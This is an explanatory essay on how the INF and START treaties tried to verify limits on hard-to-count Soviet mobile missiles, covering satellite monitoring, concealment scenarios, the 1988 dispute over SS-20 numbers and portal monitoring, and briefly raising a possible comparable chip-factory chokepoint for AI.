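# Hidden mobile missiles and the monitoring of the INF and START treaties, with the question of a comparable chokepoint for AI

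## Why mobile missiles were hard to count

A mobile missile is carried and fired from a truck or railcar, so a foreign power cannot be sure where to look for it. The Soviet Union began to field a new generation of these missiles in 1977, and the United States then faced the problem of agreeing limits on weapons it could not reliably count with satellites alone. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned one class of mobile missiles, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 capped another. Both treaties let each country station inspectors at the gate of a missile factory in the other. A similar question now arises for artificial intelligence, which is whether governments could keep count of the specialised chips that train large AI models by watching the few factories that make them.

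### Counting from above

The first American and Soviet limits on long-range missiles needed no inspectors. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement, part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), in Moscow on 26 May 1972. According to the State Department's account, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, much research had gone into ways of checking such an agreement without entering the other side's territory. Under Article V, reproduced in *1972 SALT I* (1972), each party would use its own "national technical means of verification" and would neither interfere with the other's nor deliberately conceal things from them.

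National technical means are a state's own systems for monitoring another state from outside that state's territory. *Verification Technologies* (1990), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress on how to monitor START, includes a 1983 State Department definition. It lists photographic satellites, aircraft with radars and optical sensors, and stations at sea and on land that pick up telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits by radio during a test flight. Satellites did most of the counting. *The technology of verification*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), recounts that by 1961 they could already photograph large areas of the Soviet Union sharply enough to show missile silos.

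That kind of camera is well suited to monitoring silos, which are large, concrete-lined holes that take a long time to dig and stay where they are. The intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) of the day, land-based missiles with a range above 5,500 km, needed a silo to be fired, so negotiators could count each silo as one missile. The Interim Agreement, as quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, barred both sides from starting to build additional "fixed, land-based" ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. The Congressional Research Service (1982) observed that the agreement limited launchers instead of missiles or warheads partly because of what each side could monitor. SALT II, which the two leaders signed in 1979 but the Senate never approved, added counting rules, which fix in advance what counts against a limit and how many warheads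 each object is assumed to carry.

Submarines and bombers also move, but they are hard to hide. A missile submarine needs a shipyard and a home port, and the Soviet Union normally kept a high percentage of its fleet in port. An analyst who knows a submarine's class also knows how many launch tubes it has. An American B-1B bomber is about 150 feet long and needs a long runway, an assembly hall built to its size and guarded storage for its weapons. The bomber limits were so generous that the Office of Technology Assessment found it difficult even to identify a reason for cheating on them.

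### Three missiles on wheels

Three Soviet missiles matter most here, usually known in English by their NATO names. The SS-20 had two stages (rocket sections, each with its own motor), carried three warheads and flew about 5,000 km, far enough to reach all of Western Europe. Its deployment began in early 1977, according to *INF Treaty*, a reference page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). In December 1979, NATO responded by deciding to negotiate and, if the talks failed, to station 572 American missiles in Europe.

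The other two were three-stage ICBMs with ranges of roughly 10,000 km. The SS-25, which the Russians call Topol, carried a single warhead and travelled by road. The SS-24 carried ten warheads, and was based partly in silos and partly on trains. At the start of 1990, 240 of the Soviet Union's 1,373 ICBMs were mobile, according to figures reprinted by the Office of Technology Assessment.

Both countries wanted such missiles because they were harder to target than missiles in silos. A silo doesn't move, so an enemy with enough accurate warheads can aim one or two at every silo and try to destroy the force before it launches. To destroy a missile on a truck, the enemy must first find the truck. In the mid-1980s a US National Intelligence Estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict*, predicted that mobile ICBMs would help make the Soviet force significantly better able to survive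 an attack. It also predicted that they would make it easier to reload launchers with reserve missiles and fire again.

The United States never fielded a mobile ICBM, though it considered a mobile version of its large MX missile and planned a small ICBM to be carried by truck. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that close to half of a force of 500 small ICBMs would survive the threat it expected if SALT-type limits held. A Soviet build-up beyond those limits could have reduced the number of survivors. American planners who wanted mobile missiles thus had their own reason to want a verifiable ceiling on Soviet warheads.

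When a state hides its mobile missiles from an enemy's targeting officers, it also hides them from the enemy's treaty monitors, who use the same satellites. In her chapter of *Exploring Options for Missile Verification*, edited by Podvig (2022), the nuclear arms control specialist Amy Woolf considers fixing a sensor to every missile, which would settle the count at once. She rejects the option because the sensors might also let each side track and target the other's missiles in a war, which neither would accept. The negotiators needed a method that would reveal how many missiles existed without revealing where they were from hour to hour.

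Mobility could also reduce the danger from cheating. If a country's own missiles are hard to find, a few hundred illegal warheads on the other side may not be enough to threaten them, as the Office of Technology Assessment noted in a footnote. This argument was of limited use to the United States in 1990, because all the mobile ICBMs then in service were Soviet.

### What a photograph could no longer establish

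Woolf describes the task as counting each unique missile and then confirming that the count includes all of them. Satellite photographs don't do either very well when the missiles can move. If a satellite photographs nine silos in one district on Monday and nine in another on Thursday, there are eighteen silos. If it photographs nine missile trucks at one base on Monday and nine at another on Thursday, there may be eighteen trucks, or the same nine may have driven from the first base to the second. In either case, more trucks may have been parked under trees on both days.

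Canisters made mobile missiles even harder to count. A mobile missile travels in a canister, a sealed tube that is used for shipping, storage and launch and hides the missile inside it. The canister also protects the missile and performs many of the functions of a silo's equipment, so the launch site can be small and simple. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that, because of canisters, missiles in storage matter for treaty design as well as missiles in the field.

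Because the launchers moved, American photo-interpreters counted their bases and garages. SS-20 units were stationed at bases with a recognisable layout, and each launcher had its own garage with a sliding roof. The CIA's *Soviet Mobile Missile Summary* (1982), a declassified report on satellite imagery, listed 38 bases, 36 of them complete or nearly so, and projected from past construction that they would eventually hold 345 garages. The interpreters also monitored the plant at Bryansk that made garage components, but they had usable pictures from only seven days in the reporting period. That was too few to estimate the rate of production, so they gave their figures as minimums.

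This worked tolerably well for launchers at their home bases, but the same report shows where it failed. At one rail transfer point, a probable launch battalion with three launchers and at least ten support vehicles was driving out about ten hours after an earlier picture had shown no battalion there. At several bases the Soviets had built dummy SS-20 vehicles, some wooden and some under camouflage. At Kivertsy, in the western USSR, nine missile canisters disappeared from a storage site between one set of photographs and the next. The analysts suggested that the canisters might have gone to a nearby building or a new base, but could not say which.

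Newer missiles were even harder to count. By the end of 1984 the Soviet Union had flown the SS-25 fifteen times. For several of those tests, analysts inferred the launch position from patches of cleared or melted snow. The CIA's *Soviet Mobile Missile Activity 1 October-31 December 1984 Summary Report 26* (1985) states that analysts had still not identified either the launcher or the canister, and attributes this to effective Soviet camouflage. Ten years earlier, they had identified the SS-20's canister in the same month as its first flight.

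### Launchers and missiles

The launcher is the vehicle or railcar that carries, raises and fires the missile. When missiles were kept in silos, few people outside the profession needed to distinguish launchers from missiles. A newspaper story in October 1985 missed the distinction. The Dutch government had said it would accept 48 American cruise missiles if the Soviet Union had more than 378 SS-20s on 1 November. Mikhail Gorbachev had just announced that he was cutting the number on alert against Western Europe to 243 and would dismantle some launchers. An American official, H. Allen Holmes, told reporters in Brussels that intelligence agencies had seen no dismantling. "We still count 441 launchers," he said. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet SS-20 Force Not Cut, U.S. Asserts* opened its report of the same remarks by describing a force of 441 SS-20 missiles.

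Satellites supported the first number and could not support the second. A crew can reload a launcher from a stock of spare missiles, so the total depends on how many spares exist:

missiles = launchers × (1 + spare missiles per launcher)

A force of 441 launchers with no spare missiles has 441 missiles and, at three warheads each, 1,323 warheads. One spare per launcher would double both totals, but photographs of the launchers would look the same. American agencies disagreed for years about how many SS-20 missiles there were.

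A spare missile is called "non-deployed" in treaty language, meaning that a party owns it but does not have it on an operational launcher. Such missiles are legitimate, since any force needs replacements and test rounds, but a large hidden stock with launchers to match would allow a breakout, a rapid rise above a treaty limit with weapons prepared beforehand. Monitoring remained difficult after the Soviet Union dissolved. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992) concluded that American intelligence could count deployed silo-based ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers "with virtual certainty" and deployed mobile ICBMs "adequately". It described the ability to monitor non-deployed mobile ICBMs as "questionable", even with all the inspections that START provides.

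### The INF Treaty and START

Fetter and Rodionov point out in *Verifying START* that limits on things satellites cannot count well require considerable cooperation between the monitoring and monitored countries. In 1972 the Soviet Union offered no cooperation beyond not interfering with the satellites, but in 1987 it agreed to a great deal.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. It banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, whatever warhead they carried, and gave the parties three years to destroy them and their launchers. A ban is easier to monitor than a limit, because after the three years a single SS-20 anywhere was a violation and nobody had to count how many there were. Each side listed its missiles and the facilities that held them, and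 these declared sites were open to the other's inspectors. The treaty also provided for portal monitoring, the permanent inspection of what leaves a factory's gate, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Inspections ended in 2001. The United States withdrew in August 2019 after accusing Russia of fielding a prohibited cruise missile, which Russia denied.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START on 31 July 1991, after nine years of negotiation and five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. It entered into force in 1994 with Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan in the Soviet Union's place. The treaty limited long-range missiles and bombers and the warheads they carried, with separate ceilings for mobile ICBMs in the field and in storage. Since some SS-25s and SS-24s remained legal, a monitor who saw one could not tell from the sighting alone whether it was within the permitted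 number. An illegal missile could also use the garages, crews and repair shops that served the legal ones. For this reason, the Office of Technology Assessment would have preferred, purely for ease of monitoring, a ban on either the road-mobile or the rail-mobile type. The negotiators chose a limit instead, so they had to find ways to tell permitted missiles from those that exceeded it.

| Date | Event |
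|---|---|
| May 1972 | Nixon and Brezhnev sign SALT I; satellites alone check it |
| Early 1977 | The Soviet Union begins to deploy the SS-20 |
| October 1981 | INF talks begin; the Soviet Union walks out in November 1983 |
| February 1983 | First flight test of the SS-25 |
| January 1985 | The two governments agree to resume talks |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty |
| June 1988 | The INF Treaty enters into force |
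| July 1991 | The United States and the Soviet Union sign START |
| 1994 | START enters into force |
| May 2001 | INF inspection rights end |
| December 2009 | START expires |
| February 2011 | New START, its successor, enters into force |
| August 2019 | The INF Treaty ends |
| February 2026 | New START expires |

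## Listing the ways extra missiles could be hidden

Nobody can search a country the size of the Soviet Union, so the treaties' designers had to work out in advance how the other side might cheat. Under a 1977 amendment to American law, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had to tell Congress how well the United States could verify each element of a proposed agreement, on the assumption that the other side would try to conceal things, according to a February 1988 New York City Tribune article included in CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). When Senate hearings on the INF Treaty opened in January 1988, the agency had not delivered its report. William Burns, the incoming director, agreed that it owed one and said that work was under way.

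A concealment scenario describes how a state could hold more missiles than it declares, including the steps and facilities it would need. Each step gives a monitor something to look for, such as a convoy, a delivery of rocket motors or a crew in training. Most of the worries of the 1980s fit into five scenarios. A government could leave missiles out of its first declaration, build them at an undeclared plant, or ship them out of a legal plant in disguise. It could also stockpile spare missiles for its legal launchers, or mix undeclared missiles with legal ones during exercises.

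### Leaving missiles out of the declaration

A country could most easily hide missiles it had already built. Before making the declaration that both treaties required, it would move some missiles from known bases and depots to buildings it did not intend to list. It would then alter its production and unit records to match the number it declared, and guard and maintain the hidden missiles for as long as it wanted to be able to use them. It would also have to hide launchers, because a crew cannot fire an SS-20 without one. But it would need no new factory, and it would finish moving the missiles, the most conspicuous step, before any inspector arrived.

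In *The Verification Issue*, a Heritage Foundation paper published a few months before the INF signing, Dewey (1987) imagined that the Soviet Union accepted the American estimate of 440 SS-20 launchers but really had 800. A treaty that halved the force would then leave it with 400 launchers, while the United States believed it had 220. Dewey thought 800 was not inconceivable after eight years of production, but he offered no evidence for the number, and launchers were what satellites counted best. He also accepted that a complete ban would make the problem easier.

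An SS-20 was about 56 feet long, and Dewey thought any tunnel or moderately sized building could conceal one. If the owner took it apart, the stages would fit into something smaller. American negotiators worried enough about this to hold up the treaty. On the evening of 6 December 1987, two days before the signing, the two delegations in Geneva were still arguing over the American demand that inspectors be allowed to look inside buildings large enough for a rocket stage but too small for a whole SS-20. According to a New York Times article by Michael Gordon in the same CIA file, the chief American negotiator, Maynard Glitman, lost patience and announced that he was leaving. His Soviet counterpart then gave way, and they initialled the text shortly after midnight.

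### The argument over 650 missiles

The Soviet Union declared 650 SS-20 missiles. In the last week of January 1988, Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the treaty's most determined opponent, released a letter asking Reagan to have the ratification debate halted until American agencies settled whether that number was right. Helms cited a draft estimate from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) but did not give its classified figure. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Defenders Fire Back at Helms* reported from its own sources that the DIA believed the Soviets had about 1,000 of the missiles. It also reported that CIA estimates had consistently been lower, closer to 650. Helms told Reagan he was afraid that somebody would weaken the DIA's estimate before the agencies finished reviewing it.

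The New York City Tribune published a fuller set of numbers a week later. The CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau had estimated 550 to 600 missiles in 1987, then raised their estimate to 700 after the Soviets declared 650. The DIA estimated 1,000 to 1,200. A draft of the National Intelligence Estimate, the document in which the agencies try to agree on a common view, put the number at 950. The newspaper also reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had pressed the DIA's director, Leonard Perroots, to lower his figure, and that he refused, saying no new intelligence cast doubt on it.

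The account of that meeting relies on unnamed officials and deserves some caution. The article also misreads the treaty, claiming that the Soviets would keep a right to any missiles beyond the declared number, when the treaty banned every SS-20. But other reporting fits its figures. A Christian Science Monitor report, also in the CIA file, said Helms had accused the Soviets of concealing 165 to 300 SS-20s, and 300 is the difference between 950 and 650.

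The agencies broadly agreed that the Soviets had 441 launchers, so the dispute was really about spares. If each estimate is divided by 441, the disagreement looks like this:

| Who gave the figure | SS-20 missiles | Spare missiles per launcher |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and State Department, 1987 | 550–600 | 0.25–0.36 |
| Soviet declaration | 650 | 0.47 |
| CIA and State Department, after the declaration | 700 | 0.59 |
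| Draft National Intelligence Estimate, early 1988 | 950 | 1.15 |
| DIA | 1,000–1,200 | 1.27–1.72 |

The Soviet figure implies about one spare for every two launchers, and the DIA's implies more than one for each. The Tribune's account suggests how the DIA reached its figure. The Pentagon had always assumed at least one refire missile (a spare for a second shot) per launcher, which gave 800 to 900 missiles with the units in the field. Another 200 to 300 in storage would bring the total to 1,000 to 1,200. Some DIA analysts had made much higher estimates because two separate indications, which the newspaper did not identify, pointed to five missiles per launcher. That ratio would give more than 2,000 missiles.

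Analysts can also estimate how many missiles a factory has built by multiplying its estimated monthly output by the months of production, then subtract those fired in tests and training. For the SS-20, outsiders cannot check this calculation. CIA's *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988) is a file of background papers for a Senate hearing that February. The agency withheld several of its pages, and the released ones consist largely of an article by a retired NATO commander. CIA's *Verifying SS-20 Force Reductions* (1986) is a one-sentence cover note without the paper it introduced. Earlier in the decade, the agency had obtained only seven days of usable photographs of the plant that made parts for SS-20 garages. The declassified papers do not show whether its pictures of the missile plant were as patchy, but if they were, any production estimate would have had a wide margin of error.

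In November 1987, after a three-year study, the House Intelligence Committee warned that American surveillance could not adequately monitor the large inventories of undeployed missiles that the INF Treaty would cover. The committee had "strong confidence" in the monitoring of deployed long-range missiles, including those on mobile launchers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unequipped to Verify Some Cuts in Missiles, Report Warns*.

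The Soviet data also contained more weapons than some Americans had expected. Before the signing, Soviet negotiators said they would eliminate over 2,900 warheads across all the types the treaty covered, while American intelligence had expected at least 2,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Warheads Data Incomplete, U.S. Feels* reported that some officials attributed the difference to old SS-4 missiles in storage and to more spares than they had assumed. The later figure of 650 SS-20s was also higher than the CIA's estimate. This is mild evidence of honesty, because a government trying to understate its stock would have done better to declare 550, although it probably did not know which figure the CIA would have believed.

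The dispute went on for at least two more months. CIA (1988) papers include a note of a 25 March radio report that Helms had announced a closed committee session on hidden SS-20s. The Senate approved the treaty that spring, and the Soviets began destroying their missiles. They destroyed the last SS-20 in May 1991 at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia, where the American and Soviet team leaders signed the inspection report together. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, Harahan's official history of the American inspection agency, gives the total as 654 SS-20s. By 1 June, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, both countries had destroyed everything the treaty required them to.

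Inspectors who watch 654 missiles being destroyed can confirm that those missiles are gone, but not that there were no others. If the lower end of the DIA's range had been right, roughly 350 SS-20s would have been left over. No such stock has publicly surfaced, although the Soviet state broke up seven months after the last destruction and many of its secrets came out. The shorter-range SS-23 missiles that later turned up in Eastern Europe were a different type. The most likely explanation is that the DIA assumed too many spares. This is inferred from a lack of evidence, but hiding several hundred missiles would have required many guards to keep the secret.

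### Missiles that nobody can test

The administration's case did not depend on 650 being correct. Edward Rowny, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, testified on the treaty that January and argued that a hidden stock would lose its value because the treaty banned flight tests of the missiles it covered. After a few years at most without tests, he told the senators, the Soviets could no longer trust illegal missiles to be safe and to work. Carlucci made the same argument.

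The SS-20 burned solid fuel, which ages in storage and can crack. Manufacturers X-ray their motors for cracks, but an X-ray cannot show whether the motor will ignite on command, whether the stages will separate, or whether the guidance will still work under the vibration of flight. Armed forces find that out by firing a few missiles from the stock and assuming that the rest would perform about as well. The owner of a secret stock cannot test-fire any of them secretly, because other countries can detect a long-range missile in flight. Its last good test result therefore gets older each year, and its planners can rely less and less on the hidden missiles.

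How much decay matters depends on what the missiles are for. Helms's upper figure is 300 hidden missiles with three warheads each, or 900 warheads. If half of the missiles failed, the force would be too unreliable for a planned strike on particular airfields and command posts at the start of a war, but the remaining 450 warheads could still threaten cities. Decay also takes time, so it gives little protection in the first years after a treaty begins.

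The Soviets could also learn something from legal flights. The INF Treaty let each side dispose of up to 100 missiles by launching them, but barred both sides from encoding the data those missiles transmitted. The Soviets could also go on testing the SS-25, which the treaty did not cover and whose first stage was essentially the same as the SS-20's. Those tests would have shown how the shared design performed, but not whether a particular SS-20 still worked after ten years in a damp tunnel.

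The argument is much weaker for START because the treaty permitted mobile ICBMs and their flight tests. A hidden SS-25 would have been the same type of missile that the Soviets openly fired every year. If they rotated their stock, they could even have fired a missile from the hidden depot in a declared test.

Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser to Reagan, admitted in December 1987 that the INF Treaty could not guarantee that no missile was hidden. He said that only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of that, and that the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have such access to its own territory. He relied on the lack of tests and on the argument that a hidden force needs trained crews and bases, which monitors can detect.

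### Building more missiles

A government that had declared its stock honestly could still make new missiles in secret. It would have to build an assembly hall or convert an existing one, bring in rocket motors, guidance sets and canisters from the plants that made them, assemble the missiles, and move them to an undeclared depot. It would also need launchers and crews. This takes years and involves far more people than leaving old missiles off a list, and each delivery adds to the risk of detection by satellite or through an informant.

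Dewey still considered it feasible. He argued that a missile plant need not be very large and could pass for ordinary industry somewhere in the vast Soviet interior. American satellites concentrated on a few places that analysts already thought important. As evidence, he cited the Krasnoyarsk radar in Siberia, which American intelligence did not notice for about 18 months because nobody knew to look there. The United States regarded the radar as a breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences.

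The example gives reasons both to expect and to doubt that analysts would find a secret missile plant early. A plant making 50 missiles a year would need six years to make 300, with deliveries coming in throughout, and if American analysts found it after 18 months, it would have made 75. But a large radar is recognizable by its appearance, while satellites might photograph a converted tractor factory every week without any analyst wondering what it shipped at night.

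START's negotiators did not fully close this route. Linton Brooks, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the final treaty gave less confidence than an earlier American proposal would have that undeclared facilities were not producing, storing or assembling extra mobile ICBMs or their motors. The committee, like the CIA's director, found scenarios of covert production and deployment "particularly worrisome". It took some comfort from the collapse of the Soviet Union, because supply chains that had linked Soviet republics now crossed international borders. A hidden assembly hall in one country might have to order parts from another. But the committee noted that Russia and Ukraine were interested in turning ICBMs into space rockets, and that using mobile missiles or launchers for this could make monitoring difficult. A plant with a declared civilian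 business would have an innocent explanation for many of its deliveries.

### Sending an SS-20 out as an SS-25

A cheater could avoid building a secret plant by using a legal one. The Votkinsk plant had made the SS-20 and was now making the SS-25. The two missiles had nearly identical first stages, so the plant already had much of what an SS-20 needed. Workers could assemble an SS-20, seal it in an SS-25 canister and ship it by rail as an SS-25. A crew would then take it to a hidden depot or keep it at an SS-25 base. An SS-25 base would be suitable because the two missiles' bases looked alike and their launchers were very similar, according to Dewey, who also reported that the Soviets had already converted some SS-20 bases for the SS-25.

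If one missile were disguised as another, the disguise would have to go undetected at the factory gate, on the railway and at the base. A photograph of the sealed canister would not reveal it, but an inspector who could measure the contents would have a better chance of finding it, since the two missiles differ in size.

In November 1987, a senior State Department official told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans wanted access to SS-25 facilities because conservatives in the Senate would want assurance that the Soviets were not "secretly producing SS-20s in those SS-25 plants" for later use. Soviet negotiators replied that satellites could already distinguish the two missiles, and that it would make little sense to build and hide a smaller missile in place of a bigger one.

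The first half of that answer works only if the missile is out of its canister. The second half is stronger, because the INF Treaty set no limit on the SS-25, which could also reach Western Europe. A Soviet planner who wanted to threaten Bonn or Brussels could aim legal SS-25s at them, as one opponent of the treaty pointed out in a January 1988 opinion article. Every disguised SS-20 would also take up factory capacity that could have produced an ICBM. But the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so a planner who was short of missiles and had plenty of warheads might have preferred the SS-20. The incentive to hide SS-20s would also grow once START capped the number of ICBM warheads.

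The Soviets raised a similar concern about the United States. American sea-launched cruise missiles were essentially the same as the ground-launched ones that the treaty banned, and came from the same plants, so Soviet negotiators asked to inspect the production lines there.

### Spares and exercises

A government can increase the number of missiles it can fire without adding launchers by storing spare missiles near its bases. After the first launch, a crew meets a transport vehicle at an agreed place, lifts a second canister onto the launcher and fires again. The launchers are all legal and their number never changes, so a monitor who watches only the garages sees nothing unusual. The monitor would have to look for storage depots, cranes and reloading exercises, since a crew that has never reloaded in the field is unlikely to manage it in a nuclear war.

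This problem shaped the INF talks well before the two sides agreed on a ban. In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to "liquidate" the missiles that a Soviet proposal would make surplus in Europe. *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"*, a history by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that Staples (1988) circulated, explains why the Americans refused. It became clear that the Soviets would destroy only one missile for each surplus launcher. They could keep the other spares, and nothing would stop them from stockpiling new missiles for the European theatre. The ban of 1987 solved the problem for the SS-20 by making every spare illegal, but it returned under START, which let both sides keep spares.

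In June 1992 the CIA's director told the Senate that his agency could "neither confirm nor refute" the Soviet figures for non-deployed missiles. He thought some undeclared missiles might be in storage at sites the agency had not identified. But he judged that the Soviets had not run a large programme to store several hundred or more undeclared long-range missiles, which still left room for a few dozen, and perhaps more.

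A government that also wants extra launchers can hide them among the legal ones. When a legal unit leaves its garages for an exercise, the undeclared vehicles leave their own shelters and join it, or use the same roads and clearings. Their crews can train in daylight because missile trucks are expected in a missile deployment area. When the exercise ends, the legal launchers return to their garages and the others go back into hiding. This solves the training problem that Nitze was counting on, as long as a permitted missile looks enough like the undeclared one.

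To catch this, a monitor has to count every launcher at nearly the same moment. If a treaty allows nine launchers at a base and a satellite finds five in the garages and six in the forest within the hour, two are illegal. Pictures taken a day apart would not prove a violation, because the same launcher could appear in both places. Trees and netting make the count harder, and START did little to discourage their use as cover. It banned concealment measures in general but exempted "cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases and deployment areas". The Senate committee pointed out that the treaty defined neither "concealment measures" nor "concealment practices", which left room for argument about what a unit in the field was allowed to cover.

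Even so, this is a risky way to cheat. It requires bringing the illegal launchers into the area where the monitor is most likely to be looking, and a single well-timed photograph could expose them. A government that left the same missiles in a warehouse would run less risk, but its crews would have no field experience.

### The SS-16s at Plesetsk

The United States had already accused the Soviet Union of secretly deploying the SS-16, a mobile ICBM whose deployment SALT II prohibited. The SS-16 was closely related to the SS-20. An unsigned article on the military history site Weapons and Warfare describes it as essentially an SS-20 with a third stage.

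*Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (McClure, 1984) accuses the Soviets of covertly deploying 100 to 200 SS-16s at the Plesetsk test range in northern Russia. James McClure, a Republican senator from Idaho who was critical of the US response to Soviet violations, placed this list of accusations in the Congressional Record. A test range, like a field exercise, is convenient cover for such a deployment because missiles, launchers and crews belong there. An analyst who sees them cannot easily tell whether they are there for a test or deployed for use in war.

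McClure printed President Reagan's report to Congress alongside his own list. The report is more careful. It covers seven issues, while McClure's list has twelve charges under SALT II alone. The wording of its covering message and findings varies with the government's level of confidence. The government stated without qualification that the Soviet Union was violating SALT II by encoding its missile test data, but said that the Krasnoyarsk radar "almost certainly" broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The radar was a building that satellites could photograph repeatedly. With the same satellites, the government concluded only that the Soviet Union had "probably violated" the ban on deploying the SS-16, a mobile missile. Neither the message nor the summary of the SS-16 issue gives a number of missiles.

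The legal position was also complicated because the United States had signed SALT II but decided in 1981 not to ratify it. The administration considered Soviet actions contrary to the agreement before that decision to be violations of a legal obligation, and later ones to be violations of a political commitment. American officials had raised all seven issues with the Soviets and reported receiving no satisfactory answers.

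McClure's figure of 100 to 200 missiles therefore remained an accusation. Officials had found the deployment "probable" but had made no finding that supported the number. More photographs were unlikely to settle the question, because there were no inspectors at Plesetsk and no agreed list of the missiles that belonged there.

The INF and START negotiators had different measures for the different scenarios, as this table shows. A unique identifier is a number on each missile that no other missile has. In a cooperative display, a country moves its launchers into the open so that the other country's satellites can count them.

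| Scenario | What the cheater needs | Where a monitor might see it | Measure aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving missiles out of the first declaration | Existing missiles and launchers, unlisted buildings, false records | The move into hiding; earlier estimates that exceed the declaration | First inspections of declared sites; ban on flight tests (INF) |
| Building missiles at an undeclared plant | Assembly hall, motors, canisters, launchers, years of work | Construction and deliveries | Satellites; visits to suspect sites (START); unique identifiers |
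| Shipping an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister | A legal SS-25 plant and a suitable canister | The factory gate; an SS-25 base | Portal monitoring |
| Keeping extra spares for legal launchers | Missiles, depots, cranes, reload practice | Depots and reload exercises | Limits on non-deployed missiles; unique identifiers |
| Mixing undeclared missiles with legal ones on exercise | Matching launchers, crews, nearby shelters | Garages and field sites, if photographed almost together | Limits on where launchers may go; cooperative displays; unique identifiers |

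## Choosing what to count

Before any of these measures could work, the negotiators had to decide whether to ban mobile missiles or only limit them. If they chose a limit, they also had to agree which objects counted towards it.

### A ban or a limit

Fetter and Garwin point out in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* that a single sighting is enough to prove a breach of a ban. To prove a breach of a limit, the monitor has to count more missiles than the treaty allows, and finish counting before the missiles move.

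Suppose a treaty allows 300 launchers and the owner has 330. If a set of satellite photographs catches 60 per cent of them, the analyst counts 198 and the owner seems to be well within the limit. The photographs would have to catch more than 300 of the 330, or 91 per cent, before the total proved anything. Now suppose instead that the treaty bans the launchers and the owner has secretly kept 30. If each one has only a 5 per cent chance of appearing in the photographs, the chance that at least one appears is:

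1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

This assumes that the 30 chances are independent. They would not be if all the launchers stood in one tunnel, so a real monitor would probably do worse. But the monitor needs to find only one launcher to show a violation of the ban, compared with 301 to show a violation of the limit.

A limit also permits training, repairs and test flights, which a cheater can use as cover for illegal weapons. A complete ban would end that cover. Fetter and Garwin still thought a ban unrealistic for many weapons, and proposed tagging the permitted ones so that any untagged weapon would be illegal.

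### Double zero

The INF negotiators agreed on a complete ban only late in the talks. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev had provisionally agreed to remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe and let each side keep 100 warheads elsewhere. At three warheads per missile, the Soviet Union could have kept 33 SS-20s in Asia, with bases, crews and spares to support them. An American analyst who saw an SS-20 on a railway wagon in Siberia could not have called it a violation. In a crisis, the Soviets could also have moved the missiles back west by rail.

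On 22 July 1987 Gorbachev accepted a global ban, Dewey reported the following month. Diplomats called it the "double zero" because it covered two classes of missile, those with ranges of 1,000 to 5,500 km and those with ranges of 500 to 1,000 km. Once the Soviets had destroyed their missiles, they would have no legitimate use for an SS-20 launcher, crew or test flight anywhere. The main way left to disguise SS-20 activity was to pass it off as activity involving the SS-25, a similar missile that stayed legal.

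### The ban that START did without

The United States at first wanted to ban mobile ICBMs too. In October 1985 Moscow offered to halve strategic nuclear forces if Reagan gave up the Strategic Defense Initiative, his missile-defence programme. The United States made its own proposal in November, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks*, and its position came to include this ban. American officials argued that nobody could verify a limit on mobile ICBMs and that Congress would probably reject a treaty with such a limit.

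A ban on mobile missiles would also have kept Soviet ICBMs in silos, where American warheads could reach them. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of the START talks, describes a Soviet government worried that new American weapons could destroy its ICBMs, the backbone of its strategic forces. It concludes that the Reagan administration used talk of stability to justify an attempt to tip the nuclear balance. The ban would have fitted that aim, so the Soviets had reason to doubt that verification was the only motive for it, even if the verification argument was sound.

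The ban became awkward for Washington once it planned mobile missiles of its own. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush wanted to move 50 Peacekeeper (MX) missiles, each with ten warheads, from silos to trains. He also wanted to revive the Midgetman, a small ICBM with a truck-like launcher. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that House and Senate negotiators argued bitterly over the plan for most of that September.

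In *Note From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Brent Scowcroft advised Bush to keep the ban until Congress had acted on the programme and officials had resolved their concerns about verification. He attached a memorandum from Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, who argued that the United States would lose all its leverage over Soviet verification if it accepted mobile ICBMs first. Cheney also feared a treaty under which only the Soviets had mobile ICBMs and nobody could verify the limits on them, which he thought could not be ratified.

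By then the ban was largely a bargaining position. In June 1989 the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Emphasize Verification Measures at New Missile Talks in Geneva* reported that the administration did not want to drop it and then find that Congress would fund neither the MX nor the Midgetman. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, suggested barring the Soviets from building any kind of mobile missile the United States did not build. American officials were saying privately that the United States would drop the ban as soon as Congress funded either missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Not Dragging Feet but Is Cautious on New Arms Pact*.

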